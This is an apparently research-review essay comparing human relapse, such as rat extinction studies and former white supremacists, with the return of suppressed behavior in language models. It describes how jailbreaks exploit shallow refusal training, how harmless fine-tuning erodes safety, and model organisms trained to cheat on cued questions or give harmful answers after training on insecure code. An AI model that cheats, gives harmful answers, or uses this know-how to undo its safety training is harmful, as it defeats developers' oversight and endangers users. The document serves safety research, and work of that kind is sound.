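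People also have more say in what they learn next than language models do. Toddlers, for example, switch without help between learning by watching and learning by acting. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports on a 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik propose a controller that would switch an AI system between the two.

If developers do close the gap, post-training will no longer be the final influence on a model's behavior. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from whether its users are satisfied. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it and no developer has chosen the change. Safety training is especially vulnerable to this kind of drift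 because its effects are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests, as one remedy, giving such a model a small amount of character training every day before it goes back into service. This would roughly correspond to the convert's regular return to her congregation, except that the developer would decide whether the model took part.

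## How suppressed behavior returns in language models

Daily character training would guard against drift in a model that keeps learning. Suppressed behavior can also return in three ways in models that don't learn from use. Someone can train the model on examples of the old behavior. Someone can train it on unrelated material, such as mathematics problems, and bring the behavior back by accident. Or a user can write a prompt that brings it out without changing the weights.

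Each way a suppressed behavior can return gives different evidence about what suppression left in the network. If a model becomes deceptive again after training on mathematics problems, which don't teach deception, the tendency was probably still there. The same conclusion is supported when a prompt brings back a behavior it doesn't describe. A return after training on the old behavior is weaker evidence, because that training could teach the behavior to a model that had never shown it. To learn much from such a return, researchers have to give the same training to a model that never showed the behavior and compare the two.

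### Refusals that depend on their opening words

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, generally by putting the model in a situation that the training covered poorly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Xiangyu Qi et al., 2025) offers one explanation of why this works. According to the summary in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang et al., 2026), the paper found that standard safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal is usually clear from its first words, and the rest follows from them, so training can produce refusals by changing little more than the opening.

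Safety training is fragile if it changes only how a model opens its answers. In an invented example, a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 10 percent of the time before safety training. When it opens by complying, it goes on to give the harmful answer 95 percent of the time. It therefore gives harmful answers to 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of such requests. Safety training raises the share of refusing openings to 99 percent but doesn't change the 95 percent figure, so harmful answers fall to about 1 percent. If an unusual prompt or later training then lowers the share of refusing openings to 60 percent, harmful answers rise to 38 percent. If the model had also learned to switch to refusing after a compliant opening, and finished the harmful answer only 10 percent of the time, it would give harmful answers to only 4 percent of requests.

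This explanation fits refusals better than habits with no typical opening, such as flattery. But suppression can also be narrow in other ways, and a prompt can fall outside it even when no one intends an attack. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that change their answers to multiple-choice questions because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with or without the hint. They applied four versions of this training to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, always putting the hint before the question.

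All four versions made both models follow wrong hints less often. But when the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two versions reduced hint-following by less than a tenth in either model, and a third version made Llama follow hints more often than before training. The invented model that learned to be polite in chats but kept swearing in code comments failed in the same way. Training with hints in several positions made one version also work when the hint came at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the hint came first.

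The training had also made the models ignore correct hints about as much as wrong ones. They had learned to give less weight to hints in a certain place rather than to judge whether a hint was right.

### The elasticity account

Qi and colleagues explain why refusals are easy to get around, but not why a model should drift back toward its earlier behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a general reason, which they call elasticity. An aligned model is elastic if some simple procedure can bring it back to within a fixed distance of its state before alignment, using far less data than the alignment took. They divide elasticity into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original pattern of outputs, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to go back faster when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

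The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store. This is the ordinary training loss in different units, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well.

Ji and colleagues then consider a large dataset for pretraining, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for some later round of training. Their main theorem concerns how much worse the model compresses the first two as the last one grows. Up to a constant factor, it finds:

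loss of fit to the alignment data = k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

Here *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. For example, if a developer pretrains on 10 trillion tokens and aligns on 1 billion, *k* is 10,000. If encoding the pretraining text takes an extra 0.00001 bits per token after the later training, encoding the alignment text will take something like an extra 0.1 bits per token. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with a dataset's size corresponding to a spring's stiffness. The same force stretches both springs, but the weaker one stretches much further.

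If this is right, it would explain the second premise of the conversion argument. Pretraining would outlast post-training because there is so much more of it. Similarly, the counting agent of Brennan and colleagues needed proportionally more later experience to reverse deeper socialization.

But the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while real developers train in sequence, and it doesn't account for that order. Suppose pretraining text outnumbers alignment text by 10,000 to 1. Given a prompt of a kind that both datasets cover, a model fitted to the pooled text would answer in the style of the alignment data about once in 10,000 times. Real assistants answer as assistants nearly every time, so late training evidently has far more influence than its share of the data would suggest. Catastrophic forgetting also favors whatever a network learned last.

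Ji and colleagues identify a different main weakness in their theory, that they had to assume a particular statistical distribution for the datasets. Their case for elasticity in models trained in sequence therefore depends on the experiments.

### Testing resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, saved each one at three points during training, and collected answers from each saved version. Then they trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment. They did this with three datasets, covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety.

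Going backward gave a lower training loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes clear (0.167 against 0.235 for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on general instructions) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on truthfulness). This is consistent with a pull toward the starting point, but it could also mean only that earlier versions produce more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn.

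To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples (favorable film reviews or safe answers), then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster after a small number of negative examples and ended up lower. After the initial fast fall, the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall as rebound and the slow phase as resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretrained behavior.

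The steep fall came sooner in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also came sooner in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama comparison is the most relevant to the theory because it varies the amount of pretraining directly, but it covers only one small model and a narrow range.

In these experiments, and in much of the later work, the negative examples teach the very behavior whose return the researchers are measuring. A lower safety score could therefore mean that the model is going back to its pretrained habits or that it is learning to imitate unsafe answers. Scores fell faster after more positive training, which is harder to explain as simple imitation and is the paper's best evidence for elasticity.

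### Which ordinary examples do the damage

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training material is harmless and contains no bad behavior to imitate. The synthetic persona models, for example, became much less resistant to harmful requests after training on chemistry lessons. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used elasticity to predict which harmless examples would weaken safety most. They expected these to be the examples with the largest gradients, where the aligned model's own answer differs most from the one it is trained to give.

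Researchers fine-tuned two models on sets of 3,000 examples, chosen in different ways from 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They then measured how often each model complied with a standard set of harmful requests.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
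| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Most of the damaging examples were ordinary short-answer tasks, such as classification, that had nothing to do with harm. They gave a word or two where the aligned model would have written a paragraph.

Bach and colleagues also used a standard distance measure to compare each model's predictions with those of its pretrained and aligned versions. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their aligned versions, than training on examples with moderate gradients did. This comparison measures the direction of movement, which can't be determined from a safety score. However, the Llama model trained on the most damaging examples was still much closer to its aligned version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51).

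The size of the gradients alone doesn't seem to explain the damage to safety. If large gradients did harm only because they move a model further in every direction and safety is easily upset, capping their size should have prevented the damage, but Bach and colleagues report that it was not enough. They also checked whether large gradients pointed from the aligned parameters back toward the pretrained ones. In the last layer, large gradients did so slightly more than moderate ones, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but there was no effect in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this support for a return toward the pretrained model preliminary.

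Harmless fine-tuning provides some evidence of a pull toward pretraining, and this evidence is better than the evidence from opposite training. However, a developer can reduce the pull a good deal by leaving out certain examples. If its strength depended only on the volume of pretraining, one would not expect the choice between two sets of 3,000 harmless examples to matter so much.

### Installing a fault, removing it and bringing it back

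He et al. made the most direct comparison between retraining and unrelated training. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a fault so that they can study it. The first organism cheated on multiple-choice questions. The team trained it on 2,000 questions, 80 percent of which came with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as apparent grading code or a claim that a senior researcher had named the answer. In the training answers, the reasoning mentioned the cue partway through and adopted the option it pointed to.

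To measure cheating, the team took questions that the model answered correctly without a cue and counted how often it switched to the planted option when the cue was added. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, switched 26.1 percent of the time before it was trained to cheat and 70.3 percent afterward.

The researchers used three methods to suppress the fault, with 1,000 new questions that contained misleading cues. The first trained the model on example answers that reasoned honestly to the right option. The second rewarded the model for choosing the right option and penalized it for choosing the planted one. The third, their own method PEARL, is based on the finding that safety training tends to affect only the start of an answer.

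PEARL begins by collecting bad answers from the faulty model. In some attempts during reward training, the model answers a prompt from scratch. In others, it continues one of the bad answers, which has been cut off at a random point. The researchers score only the continuation, compare it with others from the same starting point, and adjust the model accordingly. This gives the model practice at recovering from mistakes it would rarely make on its own once the fault had become uncommon.

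The researchers then trained copies of each suppressed model further, some on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning and others on examples of the original cheating. The table gives the cheating rate for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method of suppression | Right after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 500 examples of cheating | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
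| Example answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Reward | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training on reasoning examples roughly doubled the rate of cheating, whichever method He and colleagues had used to suppress it. This looks like the accidental return that the pessimistic argument predicts, although even the highest rate, 12.4 percent, was less than half that of the original model, which nobody had trained to cheat. The researchers also did not train the original model on the reasoning examples. If doing so would have made that model follow cues more often too, part of the increase was not a return of the suppressed behavior.

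A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, changed less. After example answers had suppressed its cheating, unrelated training raised the rate only from 3.9 to 4.5 percent. Reward training alone had failed to suppress the fault, leaving the model cheating 74.8 percent of the time and giving much worse answers in general. Unrelated training on the reasoning examples then lowered the rate to 5.2 percent, so such training can evidently remove a fault as well as bring one back.

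Retraining on cheating examples raised the cheating rate much more than unrelated training did, although 500 examples had only a small effect. After 2,000 examples, models whose cheating had been suppressed by example answers or reward cheated more often than the original model, but those treated with PEARL did not. The highest rate was about half of the 70.3 percent produced by the first round of training on cheating. PEARL held up best on GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen3-4B suppression by example answers held up better after 2,000 cheating examples.

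PEARL's advantage seems to come from practice at recovery, not just from seeing bad beginnings. The researchers also gave models the same bad beginnings followed by a written correction to imitate. Those models cheated 8.4 percent of the time after suppression and 35.4 percent after training on 2,000 examples of cheating, no better than models trained on ordinary example answers.

### A fault with no particular trigger

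The second organism was emergently misaligned. After the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave harmful answers in 29.5 percent of samples on a set of open-ended questions. For example, it suggested expired medicines to a user who said they were bored. No cue triggered this behavior, so the researchers had none to target in training and used 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus 4.6.

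Here, unrelated reasoning training brought back almost none of the suppressed behavior. The rate of harmful answers fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent in the model whose behavior had been suppressed with example answers, and changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in each of the four other suppressed models tested.

When the researchers trained on insecure code again, they also trained the original model on it, which provides a baseline for the retraining results.

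| Model trained on insecure code | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Suppressed by example answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Suppressed by examples, then reward | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Suppressed by examples, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The previously misaligned models took longer to become misaligned again than the original model took to become misaligned for the first time. If suppression had only hidden the fault, they should have become misaligned faster. The safety examples may explain the result, since the original model did not get them. A fairer test would give the original model the same 500 examples before the insecure code. Another model, whose misalignment was suppressed by training it to recognize its own writing, was as easy to misalign as the original, at 25.7 percent after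 18,000 examples. This method gave no protection, but the model did not clearly become misaligned faster than the original.

The size of the return also depends on which model grades the answers. GPT-4o-mini scored these answers and had also supplied the rewards during training, so the team repeated the scoring with three other models. With one of them, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, the model suppressed by example answers was rated harmful 12.1 percent of the time before the insecure code and 13.3 percent after it, almost no increase. PEARL's rates stayed low with all three graders, never exceeding 1.4 percent. PEARL generates up to three times as many answers as ordinary reward training, but it still did better when the researchers gave ordinary reward training the same number.

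He and colleagues introduced both of these faults by fine-tuning, shortly before suppressing them. When the cheating came back, the model was returning to behavior it had recently been trained to show. It can't have been returning to its pretrained behavior, because by the end it was cheating more than the original model did. This limits how much the results can add to the conversion argument, which compares pretraining to a long upbringing. A closer human case would be someone who joins a gang at thirty, leaves at thirty-one and is tempted back at thirty-two.

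The results do show that later training can revive behavior the model learned in recent training. A developer who looked for signs of future trouble only in the base model would miss that behavior.

### How much of a relapse is only drift

The comparison missing from the cheating experiment matters because a second study included it and found a different result. Gupta and colleagues took models that had been through consistency training and fine-tuned each one for another 125 steps on ordinary instructions. Every model then followed misleading hints more often. By the obvious measure, the Gemma models had lost between 19 and 45 percent of their improvement.

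The researchers also put the original Gemma through the same fine-tuning, and it too followed hints more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an original model follows wrong hints 50 percent of the time and a treated model 20 percent, and that ordinary fine-tuning raises these rates to 56 and 26 percent. The gap between the models is still 30 points, so the fine-tuning made both more likely to follow wrong hints and left the effect of the treatment intact. Comparing the treated model only with its own earlier rate would wrongly suggest that it had lost 6 of those 30 points, or one fifth of the treatment's effect.

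The real figures were similar. Once the researchers subtracted the original model's own increase, the loss in every Gemma model was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. The largest remaining loss in Llama, in one of the four versions, was about 16 percent of the improvement, and it was also statistically uncertain. On kinds of hint that the training had not covered, some treated models got worse by more than the original did. The fine-tuning was also short. Still, a developer who had tracked only the treated models would have reported a substantial relapse where there was probably little or none.

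The increase from 5.9 to 11.1 percent that He and colleagues reported needs the same correction. Without it, the figure is an upper limit on how much of the fault came back by accident.

### Mechanisms that suppression leaves in place

Unlike the installed faults, the habit of following hints was already present in these models when the researchers got them, and part of its cause dates from pretraining. Gupta and colleagues had earlier traced the habit to a circuit of a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The circuit already exists when pretraining ends, and post-training changes when the model uses it and how strongly it acts. This fits with the finding that base models mostly don't give way to users on questions where the finished assistants do, because a model can have the circuit before it develops the habit.

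To test whether consistency training had removed the circuit, the researchers looked at the errors that hints still caused. They replaced the activity of the circuit's heads with what it would have been without the hint. This corrected between 60 and 91 percent of the errors, while doing the same to random heads corrected at most 12 percent. These errors therefore still passed through the old circuit. For two of the four kinds of training, most of the change was in earlier layers, and the training may have worked partly by reducing what reached the circuit.

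This is one of the clearest cases in the research of suppression that leaves an early mechanism in place, yet ordinary fine-tuning did little to bring the behavior back. The pessimistic argument is that earlier dispositions can return because post-training leaves them in the model. These results suggest that the claim that they can return needs separate evidence. Whether the intact circuit affected an answer depended on what engaged it, and moving the hint to the end of the prompt engaged it far more reliably than 125 steps of fine-tuning.

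Later training can also hide good behavior. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied two models that had learned long chains of reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1. On one set of harmful requests, they gave harmful answers 33 and 45 percent of the time, more than ordinary aligned models do. The researchers suspected that the reasoning training had hidden the models' capacity for safe behavior without destroying it.

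Li and colleagues first tested three established ways of adding safety reminders or examples to the prompt. All three reduced harmful answers, in the best case to 17 and 23 percent in the two models. But accuracy in school mathematics also fell, from 88 to 77 percent in one model and from 92 to 81 percent in the other. They took this trade-off as a sign that reasoning and safety compete. They then disabled the neurons that mattered most for reasoning but not for safety, and harmful answers became clearly rarer. Disabling a random 20 percent of neurons made no difference.

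The evidence from pruning is stronger than the evidence from prompts, because pruning adds no instructions. A capable model may behave more safely when reminded to, whether or not it has a dormant safety mechanism. But a pruned model that has lost much of its reasoning ability may also be less able to produce an answer that a grader would count as harmful. It is also unclear where the hidden safety came from. Li and colleagues note that reasoning models of this kind were not built on aligned models, so it can't simply be left over from earlier safety training.

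If this interpretation is right, training can mask safe behavior as well as unsafe behavior. A model that has become less safe through specialized training may then need much less repair than its behavior suggests. Li and colleagues report that small adapters on a few layers were enough to restore safe behavior while preserving reasoning ability.

### Tendencies that nobody has seen yet

In the cases so far, someone had observed the behavior before it returned. A model may also have tendencies it has never shown. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on ordinary web text mixed with about 1,000 documents describing an invented character with two unrelated traits. One, Ducky, explains science in the playful manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Another, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.

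After reading the documents, the models showed the second trait in none of their sampled answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the first trait alone, for example by having them explain science like a rubber duck. The second trait then appeared in 23 to 93 percent of the relevant answers. Models that had not read about the character never showed it after the same fine-tuning.

The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a neighboring trait, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the hidden trait appeared at most 10 percent of the time. Traits could also form chains. One set of documents linked the rubber-duck style to discouraging friendship, and another linked discouraging friendship to recommending whisky. A model then fine-tuned only on the rubber-duck style recommended whisky in 64 percent of answers, although no document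 had mentioned the two together.

Prompting the models to adopt the harmless trait, without further training, also brought out the hidden one, which appeared in 45 to 56 percent of answers. As before, models that had not been trained on the documents never showed it.

These traits were latent rather than suppressed, so their appearance isn't strictly re-emergence. But the experiments show how material from a stage much like pretraining can affect a model through a character. The persona selection model would predict this result, because the rubber-duck style is evidence that the speaker is Ducky, and Ducky discourages friendship. The experiments also blur the line between training on the old behavior and training on unrelated data, since a developer who fine-tuned a model to explain science playfully would have good reason to think the data was harmless. However, the characters were invented,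 and the documents came shortly before the fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links form in the enormous mixture of real pretraining data.

The researchers also tried removing the hidden trait before it appeared, by training the model to assign lower probability to answers that expressed it. The later fine-tuning then did not bring the trait out at all. This worked because they knew which trait to remove. They tested the removal only against the kind of fine-tuning that had revealed the trait, and did not try to teach the trait again directly.

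### Leaving less to return to

If suppression leaves the source of a behavior in place, a developer can instead try to keep it out by filtering the pretraining data. Later training or a clever prompt should then have less to revive. Ji and colleagues recommend cleaning the pretraining data as an effective way to make a model's final behavior easier to shape, but add that it isn't cost-effective. Pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens, and a developer who later finds that the filter missed a category of text would have to filter and pretrain again.

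The models in Hahm and colleagues' experiments that never read the documents illustrate the principle on a small scale. The fine-tuning and the prompts that brought out the hidden traits in other models had no such effect on them, because they had no link between the traits. The comparison with people also fails most completely here, since a developer can leave the documents out of the next model's training, but nobody can remove part of a convert's childhood.

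The same experiments show why filtering is difficult. A filter that looked for documents linking the rubber duck to whisky would have found none, because the two were linked through a third trait. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. A model that has read nothing about fraud may be less likely to commit it, but it will be worse at recognizing it. A user can also supply what the filter removed by explaining the idea in a prompt.

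Filtering the pretraining data also cannot protect a model from later training. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples introduced both the cheating and the insecure code, and even perfect filtering of the pretraining data would not have removed those examples.

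## Human relapse matched against re-emergence in models

Psychologists studied how unwanted behavior returns long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. Much of their work concerns extinction, the fading of a learned response once the outcome that reinforced it stops. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it often, and will gradually stop if the food stops. The pressing can return without any new training, so some of the original learning must have survived even though the rat seemed to have unlearned the habit.

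### Four ways an extinguished response returns

Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, list four forms of return:

- Spontaneous recovery is a return after time has passed.
- Renewal is a return in a different setting from the one where extinction took place.
- Reinstatement is a return after a reminder of the original result. A rat that learned to fear a tone because a shock followed it may fear the tone again after a mild shock on its own.
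- Rapid reacquisition is relearning that goes faster than the first learning did.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an example of spontaneous recovery. A researcher extinguished a conditioned fear in rats, then left different groups in their home cages for between 0 and 14 days before testing them. The longer the rats waited, the more fear they showed.

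According to *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*, extinction generally creates a new memory that interferes with the old one. The new memory seems to depend on where the animal acquired it, which would explain renewal.

Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, using 32 hungry rats and two kinds of chamber. One smelled of pine cleaner and had stripes on a wall, and the other smelled of lemon. For five days, each rat spent half an hour a day in one chamber, where pressing a lever earned a pellet about every 30 seconds. For the next four days, pressing earned nothing. Half of the rats had these extinction sessions in the original chamber and half in the other. Finally, every rat spent ten minutes in each chamber, again without food.

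Rats that had learned to press a lever in one chamber and stopped in another pressed more than ten times as often when they returned to the first. Rats that had learned and stopped in the same chamber pressed 67 percent more in the other, where they had never had a lever. All 32 rats pressed more outside the extinction chamber than in it. So leaving the extinction chamber was enough to revive lever pressing, but returning to the chamber where they had learned it had a much larger effect.

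Tripling the number of extinction sessions from 4 to 12 made the rats press less in both chambers, but it did not detectably shrink the difference between the chambers. In another experiment, some rats spent an extra eight and a half hours in the original chamber with the lever withdrawn, which made no measurable difference to how much they pressed once the lever was available again. The habit faded only where the rats could press the lever and got nothing for it.

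People show renewal too, but less uniformly. In a learning task reported in *Dissimilarities of neural representations of extinction trials are associated with extinction learning*, one group of participants went back to their first answers 68 percent of the time when the original setting returned, and another group did so less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers had sorted the participants by this outcome, so the size of the gap means little. But the two groups had similar error rates during extinction (19 and 17 percent), so nobody could have told from those rates who would revert.

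*Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* covers 98 participants and puts the prevalence of renewal at 25 percent by one criterion and 40 percent by another. Changing the task brought the behavior back at least as often as changing the place or person. This is relevant to language models because users constantly give them new tasks.

### From lever presses to values

A lever press is a poor analogy for a value such as honesty. It is one action in one kind of place, but honesty applies to situations a person has never met, and she can usually give reasons for it. Extinction also removes a reward without replacing it, whereas a convert takes up a new creed, and a developer who suppresses a behavior usually trains the model to do something else instead, such as refuse.

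Resurgence comes closer to this. Experimenters reward a second response while the first one fades, and when they stop rewarding the second, the first may return. Winterbauer and Bouton suggested in 2010 that resurgence may be a form of renewal, since the first response faded in a setting where the second was rewarded. If refusals work like the second response, anything that weakens them should let harmful answers return, even if nobody retrains the model to give such answers. Bach and colleagues found roughly this when they fine-tuned safe models on short, harmless answers.

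Research on extinction has helped explain why people go back to drugs. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* compares renewal in animals to what happens when patients leave treatment and return to the places where they used to take a drug. Bouton (2014), in *Why Behavior Change is Difficult to Sustain*, applies the same research to unhealthy behavior in general, which often seems easy to change in the short run. This work concerns habits and cravings, so it would be a stretch to conclude that a religious belief, such as belief in the Trinity, returns in the same way.

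### What former white supremacists describe

Some people who have given up a creed still react as though they held it. For *Addicted to Hate*, Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former members of American white supremacist groups, including the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi organizations and racist skinheads. The interviewees had belonged for 3 to 21 years. Each interview covered the person's whole life and lasted from four to more than eight hours.

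Of the 89, 74 described leaving as substantially difficult and 15 said it was not that hard. Thirty-five explicitly called hate an addiction, and 62 reported urges to return to hate or some kind of relapse.

Many of these reactions were brief and internal. One man in the study, called Teddy, still got goose bumps when he saw a swastika in a war documentary, even one in which the Germans were losing. Brent still enjoyed neo-Nazi rock music, although he rejected the lyrics and had married an African American woman.

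Other reactions led to action. Bonnie, who had left recently, lost her temper over a wrong order in a fast-food restaurant, shouted racist abuse at the worker and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. Jackson had been out for more than 15 years when he heard that his daughter was seeing a Latino man. He raged at her about bloodlines until she cried, and took about half an hour to realize what he had done.

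Simi and colleagues call these outbursts situational relapses. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"*, a paper on treating severe problem behavior, would class them as lapses because they passed. It reserves "relapse" for a more severe and prolonged return that follows a change in the behavior's consequences. A lapse can turn into a relapse if the behavior is rewarded. Bonnie felt ashamed of her outburst, but she might have been more likely to repeat it if old friends had been there to cheer.

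Several interviewees had learned to talk themselves out of old reactions. When Darren, a truck driver, noticed hostile thoughts about Mexican drivers who cut him off, he would tell himself that the other driver might be having a bad day, and that he himself was "not that guy anymore". The closest parallel in models is probably PEARL, the training method that gave them practice at recovering from the beginnings of bad answers. In both cases the old response starts and something learned later interrupts it, though Darren also knows what he is interrupting and why.

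These reactions are different from a decision to go back, which would involve a change of mind. Teddy got goose bumps in spite of what he now believed. The researchers interviewed only people who still regarded themselves as out, so the sample excluded anyone who had returned for good, and the figure of 62 out of 89 cannot be a rate of return to the movement.

The article concludes that transformation is "never complete nor total". In *White supremacy can be addictive*, a summary for general readers, Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) write that it is "rarely complete". The second wording is easier to defend because 15 people did not find leaving especially hard.

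### Matching the cases

| In people or animals | Closest case in models | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal in a new setting | A prompt in an unfamiliar format brings the behavior out | Fairly good |
| Rapid reacquisition | Retraining on the old behavior | Good, if relearning really is faster |
| Reinstatement after a reminder | Related material revives the behavior without demonstrating it | Partial |
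| Resurgence when a replacement stops paying | Unrelated training weakens refusals | Loose |
| Spontaneous recovery with time | None while the weights stay fixed | No match |
| An unwanted reaction that the person regrets | A prompt resembling the old setting brings the behavior out | Partial, since regret has no clear counterpart |
| A deliberate return to the group | None | No clear match |
| A recruiter who keeps trying different appeals | An attacker who searches systematically for a trigger | Weak |

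Renewal is probably the most useful row. When Gupta and colleagues moved a misleading hint from the start of a prompt to the end, much of the benefit of their training disappeared, as the effect of extinction did when the rats changed chambers. The rat experiments also suggest a more specific prediction. If returning to the place of learning matters more than merely leaving the place of extinction, a format that resembles the text in which a model first learned a behavior should revive it more than a format that is only unfamiliar. Researchers could test this by comparing the two formats on the same questions.

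The same pattern need not have the same cause, however. The invented model that stopped swearing in chats but kept swearing in code comments had two weights and no separate memory of extinction. The pattern in rats may need a more elaborate explanation, but in practice both can return to a behavior in any setting that the corrective training did not cover.

The consequences of a lapse differ more between people and models. Bouton's team tested renewal without food, so the rats gained nothing by pressing. Outside the laboratory, Bouton and colleagues point out, a smoker who lapses gets the cigarette, which can start a spiral into relapse. This can't happen to a model with fixed weights, because one harmful answer doesn't make another more likely in later conversations.

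Reinstatement is harder to match to anything in models, since a deployed model usually receives nothing that works like food or shock. The rubber-duck experiments come closest, since fine-tuning on a character's harmless trait brought out its unpleasant one. But the unpleasant trait had never appeared before, whereas reinstatement brings back an old response.

An attacker's search has no good human equivalent because a person changes from one attempt to the next. A former member whom a recruiter keeps contacting will remember earlier attempts, grow suspicious and perhaps stop answering the phone. An attacker can start every attempt from the same state of the model.

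The number of attempts matters too. Suppose each cue independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the old behavior. Someone who meets 300 cues in a year then has about a 3 percent chance of relapse, while an attacker who tries 30,000 prompts has a 95 percent chance of success. Even if people and models were equally stable, relapse in ordinary life would be a poor guide to how well a model withstands a deliberate search.

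### Measuring what survived

Rapid reacquisition suggests a way to measure how much of an old behavior survives suppression. Savings is the share of training that a learner is spared the second time:

savings = 1 − (examples needed to re-teach ÷ examples needed to teach the first time)

Suppose a fresh model needs to train on 1,000 examples of cheating before it cheats on half of its test questions. After researchers suppress the cheating, retraining the model to the same level takes 200 examples. The savings are 1 − 200/1,000, or 80 percent. A natural interpretation is that most of the original learning was still there.

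That conclusion needs a control, a copy of the model that never learned to cheat but otherwise received the same training, including the suppression. The extra training might have made any model quicker to learn from multiple-choice questions, even one that had never cheated. If the control needs 250 examples to learn to cheat, compared with 200 for the model that had learned before, the savings are 20 percent. If the suppression instead makes cheating harder to learn, so that the control needs 2,000 examples, the same result of 200 means savings of 90 percent.

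By the simple formula, He and colleagues' formerly misaligned models showed negative savings, though the original model was not a full control because it had not been trained on the safety examples. Relearning isn't always fast in animals either, as Bouton and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work on slow reacquisition after extinction.

Researchers can make a control fairly easily when they have installed the fault themselves, because they can keep a copy of the model from before. A control is much harder to make for dispositions that come from pretraining, which are the ones the conversion argument is about, because no copy of the model has the pretraining without the disposition. Researchers would have to pretrain a second model on text with the relevant material removed, and the two models would then differ in other ways too. Savings are therefore a better measure of whether a recently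 installed fault survives than of whether a disposition from pretraining does.

Evidence of savings for abandoned creeds is mostly anecdotal. Melanie, a former member of the American Nazi Party, told Simi and colleagues that she could listen to white power music "and within a week be back to that mindset". If she is right, her savings would be enormous. But this was a prediction, and testing it would be unethical. There is also no otherwise identical person who never joined the party and could listen to the same music for comparison.

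Another interviewee, Carter, said that he had learned to hate in less than two years and needed nine to unlearn it. This does not show how quickly he could learn it again, because an outlook that is slow to unlearn can also be slow to relearn.

### Do more committed converts revert faster?

Elasticity is the theory that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues found that models with more training on positive examples lost the trained behavior faster when later trained in the opposite direction. Bach and colleagues argue that this happens because a more deeply aligned model has moved further from its stable pretrained state, so a stronger force pulls it back. If the same were true of people, an ardent convert would lose her faith faster under pressure than a lukewarm one, a surprising prediction that one could in principle test.

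"Faster" can mean losing more points or losing a larger share of the score. Suppose one model scores 90 and another 60 on a scale where the pretrained model scores 0, and every 100 opposing examples halve whatever score is left. After 100 examples, the first model has lost 45 points and the second 30. The first has lost more points only because it started higher, since both have lost half their scores. It still leads by 45 to 30, and will stay ahead however long the halving continues.

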